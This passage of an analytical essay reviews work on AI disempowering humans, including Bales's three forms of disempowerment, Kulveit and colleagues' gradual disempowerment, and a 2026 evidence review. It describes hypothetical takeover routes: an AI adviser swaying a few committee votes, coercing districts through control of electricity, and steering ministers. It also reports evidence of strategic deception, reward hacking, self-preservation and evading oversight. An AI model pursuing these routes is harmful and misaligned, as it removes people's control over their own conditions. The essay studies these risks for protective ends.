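The paper is right that AI can take control away from people without gaining any, and this is probably the most common way it happens at present. But its definition of loss of control is too broad to show whether AI poses a new kind of danger. As the paper acknowledges, loss of control in this sense has existed for a long time. The definition even covers an earthquake that prevents people from reaching nearly all their goals, although an earthquake can't take control itself.

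### Three ways to lose power

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales starts from the opposite assumption, that AI systems do gain a great deal of power. He asks whether humans would then have less, and he thinks the obvious argument for answering yes depends on confusing two kinds of power.

In Dahl's account, power *over* someone is the ability to get her to do what she otherwise wouldn't. If one party gains illegitimate power over another, the other is by definition worse off in that respect. Power *to* do things, by contrast, needn't make anyone worse off. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich and able to do far more than before, while her patients can do more too. An AI system would gain this kind of power from money, energy and other resources that help with almost any goal.

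Bales then describes three ways in which humans could nevertheless lose out.

The first is domination, by which Bales means AI having illegitimate power over humans. Power over people can be legitimate. A good basketball coach tells the players what to do, but they agree to it and he does it for their benefit. Like the republicans, Bales allows that having power over someone can be domination even if it is never used, but he focuses on cases where AI systems use their power.

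Incapacitation means that people can no longer build good lives, for example because they can't get food and shelter or maintain friendships. An AI system could cause this by taking the land and energy people need, without giving anyone an order. Of the three, incapacitation is the closest to losing control over conditions.

Disenfranchisement means humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation. Bales imagines humans keeping most of the Earth's resources while AI systems use the rest of the galaxy to build their own civilisation. People might live very well, but nearly everything that happened would be beyond their influence. He leaves open how bad this would be.

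How far any of these would go depends largely on what Bales calls the scope of an AI system's goals. A system that advises on one share trade in the next minute has little use for vast resources, while one whose goal is to make as much money as possible, forever and by any means, could always use more. Bales concludes that if AI systems are far more capable than people and have goals as broad as the second system's, the case that humans would be disempowered is fairly strong. But he considers the arguments for those assumptions speculative.

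### Gradual disempowerment

Bales sets aside the possibility that humans lose power without AI systems seizing it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this could happen through many small improvements in AI, even if no system ever disobeys anyone.

Kulveit and colleagues start by asking why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, going on strike and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think it matters even more that both depend on people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and pay for labour about 60%. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, so even a dictator has to keep enough of them willing to cooperate.

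If machines did this work more cheaply, governments and companies would have less reason to serve people. A firm that insisted on human managers would lose business to firms that didn't, and a state that kept human generals might fear losing a war. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to countries that live off oil, where the government depends less on its citizens' taxes and the citizens tend to have less influence over it.

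They distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In the milder one, people may become richer while their share of influence shrinks. For example, if the economy grew tenfold and the share people controlled fell from 100% to 20%, they would be twice as rich but direct only a fifth of what happened. In the more severe one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many people can't afford necessities.

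The early signs might be reassuring. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise for a while as machines take over more tasks, because people are still essential for the remaining ones, but collapse before machines have taken over everything. Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people no longer depend on employers, but they depend completely on the state, which no longer needs their taxes.

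*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises three objections. The first is a guess that this kind of catastrophe is about a tenth as likely as one caused by misaligned AI or by a few people seizing extreme power. The second is that handing decisions to AI systems that share human goals could be good, since they might make better ones. The third is that people might be able to respond to the problems as they appear.

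The ten-to-one figure is only a guess. The point about handing over decisions is right as long as people can take them back, as when a rider lets her horse choose its footing, but it is much less reassuring if they can't. People may be able to respond as problems appear, but rising wages would give them little reason to act while they still had the most bargaining power.

Another objection is that people who don't work can keep their political influence. Many democracies treat pensioners very well, and Norway has remained a democracy despite its oil. These cases are encouraging but not conclusive, because Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves.

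Gradual disempowerment wouldn't necessarily mean that AI controlled humans. Thousands of systems could each follow their instructions and together produce a result that nobody chose. People would lose control over the conditions they depend on without anyone else gaining it. Their position would resemble that of gorillas losing their forest to the timber trade.

### From persuasion to takeover

Experiments show that AI can change people's minds, but they don't show that it could eventually take over. Researchers told the chatbots what to argue, participants heard one side, and most of the effect faded within months. Even a large and lasting shift in public opinion would leave people in charge of the army, the banks and the power stations.

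To turn persuasion into a takeover, an AI system would also need a goal of its own that required power, a way to keep persuading people who had begun to suspect it, and a way to make its gains permanent.

Persuasion is more dangerous when only a few people have to change their minds. Suppose a committee of nine decides whether an AI system may run the national power grid without human approval. Five members are against it. An AI adviser has a 15% chance of changing each opponent's mind, independently of the others, and it has to convert only one. Its chance of success is

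1 − 0.85⁵ ≈ 0.56.

So an adviser that fails with each opponent 85% of the time would still win this vote more often than not. If all nine members had opposed the proposal, it would have had to convert five of them, with a less than 1% chance of success. This difference is a good reason for the EU code to mention high-stakes decision-makers separately from large populations. It is also a good reason to require more than a bare majority for decisions that people can't reverse. If the committee can change its mind next month, losing one vote is much less serious than a takeover.

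### From free minds to safety

AI may never make mind control possible, but that wouldn't be enough to keep people safe, because they can be controlled without it. A man who controls his partner's money and movements doesn't need to control her beliefs, and a prison can confine inmates even if they all hate it.

An AI system that controlled a country's payments, electricity and food deliveries could coerce people in the same way. It could offer each district electricity in return for obedience. Residents would understand what was happening, and most would probably obey, with good reason. A system that had no interest in people could also harm them without coercion, by using the electricity for something else.

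An AI wouldn't have to control everyone directly either. A government rules ten million people through far fewer officials, officers and engineers. If ministers always followed an AI adviser, it would control policy through them, much as Ingham's adviser does through the autocrat. Kulveit and colleagues expect something like this, with politicians formally making the decisions but asking AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is.

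In principle, an AI system could therefore control humans by controlling only the right conditions or a few key decision-makers. Whether it could get and keep that control is harder to say, because people would have at least three sources of protection.

### Human labour

Machines still depend on people to mine copper, repair power lines and build computer chips. An AI system that seized power without being able to replace these workers would risk a strike that shut it down. Using force would also take a lot of resources. Bales points out that the system might use fewer by trading with people, as countries often do with neighbours they could attack. Trade can also give both sides more to lose from war.

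But needing workers is also a reason to control them. Bales describes a "Goldilocks zone" in which AI systems are strong enough to overpower people but still benefit from their labour or are vulnerable to their interference. Weaker systems couldn't dominate people, and much stronger ones would have little reason to. He isn't sure the zone exists, because any system that could overpower humanity might already be able to do without people.

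Being needed for their labour protects people better against starvation than against forced obedience. Slave owners' need for labour gave them a reason to keep slaves alive and an equally strong reason not to free them. If machines could do all the work, people would lose this protection as well as the power to strike, and they could end up like the working horses that engines replaced.

### Rival systems

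With several powerful AI systems, people might be able to use some against others. Bales suggests that even less capable systems under human control could help people retaliate, which would make an attack riskier for the attacker. In the imaginary country, Marta would likewise be better off with ten competing lenders, because one could refuse her a mortgage without leaving her homeless.

This protection is weaker if all ten lenders use the same company's model, because it may turn her down for the same reason each time. Rival systems could also make deals with one another at people's expense.

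Competition also does little to stop gradual disempowerment, and may speed it up. Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition pushes companies and states to replace people with AI. A lender that keeps its human loan officers, for example, may lose customers to competitors that don't. So a world with many competing AI systems is better protected against a sudden takeover by one of them, but it may move faster towards an economy that no longer needs people.

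### Organised resistance

A system can usually steer a population despite millions of separate, unpredictable choices, because those choices largely cancel out. It has much more trouble when people coordinate. In a general strike or a boycott, people deliberately align their choices, which can overwhelm the system in the same way that bad weather overwhelms the effect of the railway's fare cut.

The success of resistance also depends on whether people obey orders to suppress it. In August 1991, a coup by hardliners in Moscow collapsed within three days, partly because commanders refused to storm the Russian parliament building. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI would remove this protection by replacing soldiers and police officers who might refuse an order. AI surveillance might also detect a protest movement before it was large enough to matter.

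These worries are reasonable, but they don't show that resistance would fail. People would need only one serious attempt to succeed, so an AI system would have to detect and counter every one. People would have the best chance early on, when they could still switch to another bank, repair the grid by hand or vote to remove the system. But a system that does its job well would give them no obvious reason to act then.

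### The evidence in October 2026

In February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues judged in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities for loss of control. Those capabilities include evading oversight and carrying out long-term plans (Inside Privacy, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*). AI has advanced since February, so that judgement needs regular checking.

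The October review by Uuk and colleagues is more detailed, but it covers only systems available up to mid-2025. Its overall verdict was "weakly plausible", though its findings differed somewhat across the eight properties it assessed.

| Property | Rating of the evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible, with the broadest evidence (seven assessments of studies) |
| Reward hacking, or cheating to get a good score | Weakly plausible, from two studies that agree |
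| Agency, persuasion, self-preservation, and goal misgeneralisation (learning a different goal from the intended one) | Weakly plausible, from few studies or narrow experiments |
| Autonomous replication, or copying itself without help | Speculative, because the two studies disagree |
| Situational awareness, or knowing what it is and where it is running | Weakly implausible |

The rating for situational awareness is the least stable. Stricter scoring lowers it to "highly implausible", and more generous scoring could raise it to "weakly plausible". The main problem is that researchers can't easily tell whether a model knows something about itself or has only memorised facts about models like it.

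Uuk and colleagues chose some of the studies because they had been influential, and striking positive results attract more attention than negative ones. The selection therefore probably favours evidence of danger, and even so, the evidence didn't justify a stronger verdict. But the weak ratings mostly reflect poor tests, not evidence that systems are safe. Some of the best tests would be irresponsible to run, such as releasing a self-copying system on the open internet to find out whether people can get it back.

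The review also covers only part of the question. It examines whether developers could lose the ability to predict and steer a system that seeks power, but not passive loss of control or cases in which people hand decisions to AI. So it can't establish how likely gradual disempowerment is, and it would give no reason for concern about the loan system in the imaginary country if that system did exactly what its developers intended.

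Those cases would require different evidence. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of GDP produced by AI, the share of major company decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. These figures would measure how much people rely on AI, but not whether they could stop. A more direct test would be to switch off an important system for a day, as hospitals cut the mains power to test their generators, and see whether people could still get loans and wages.
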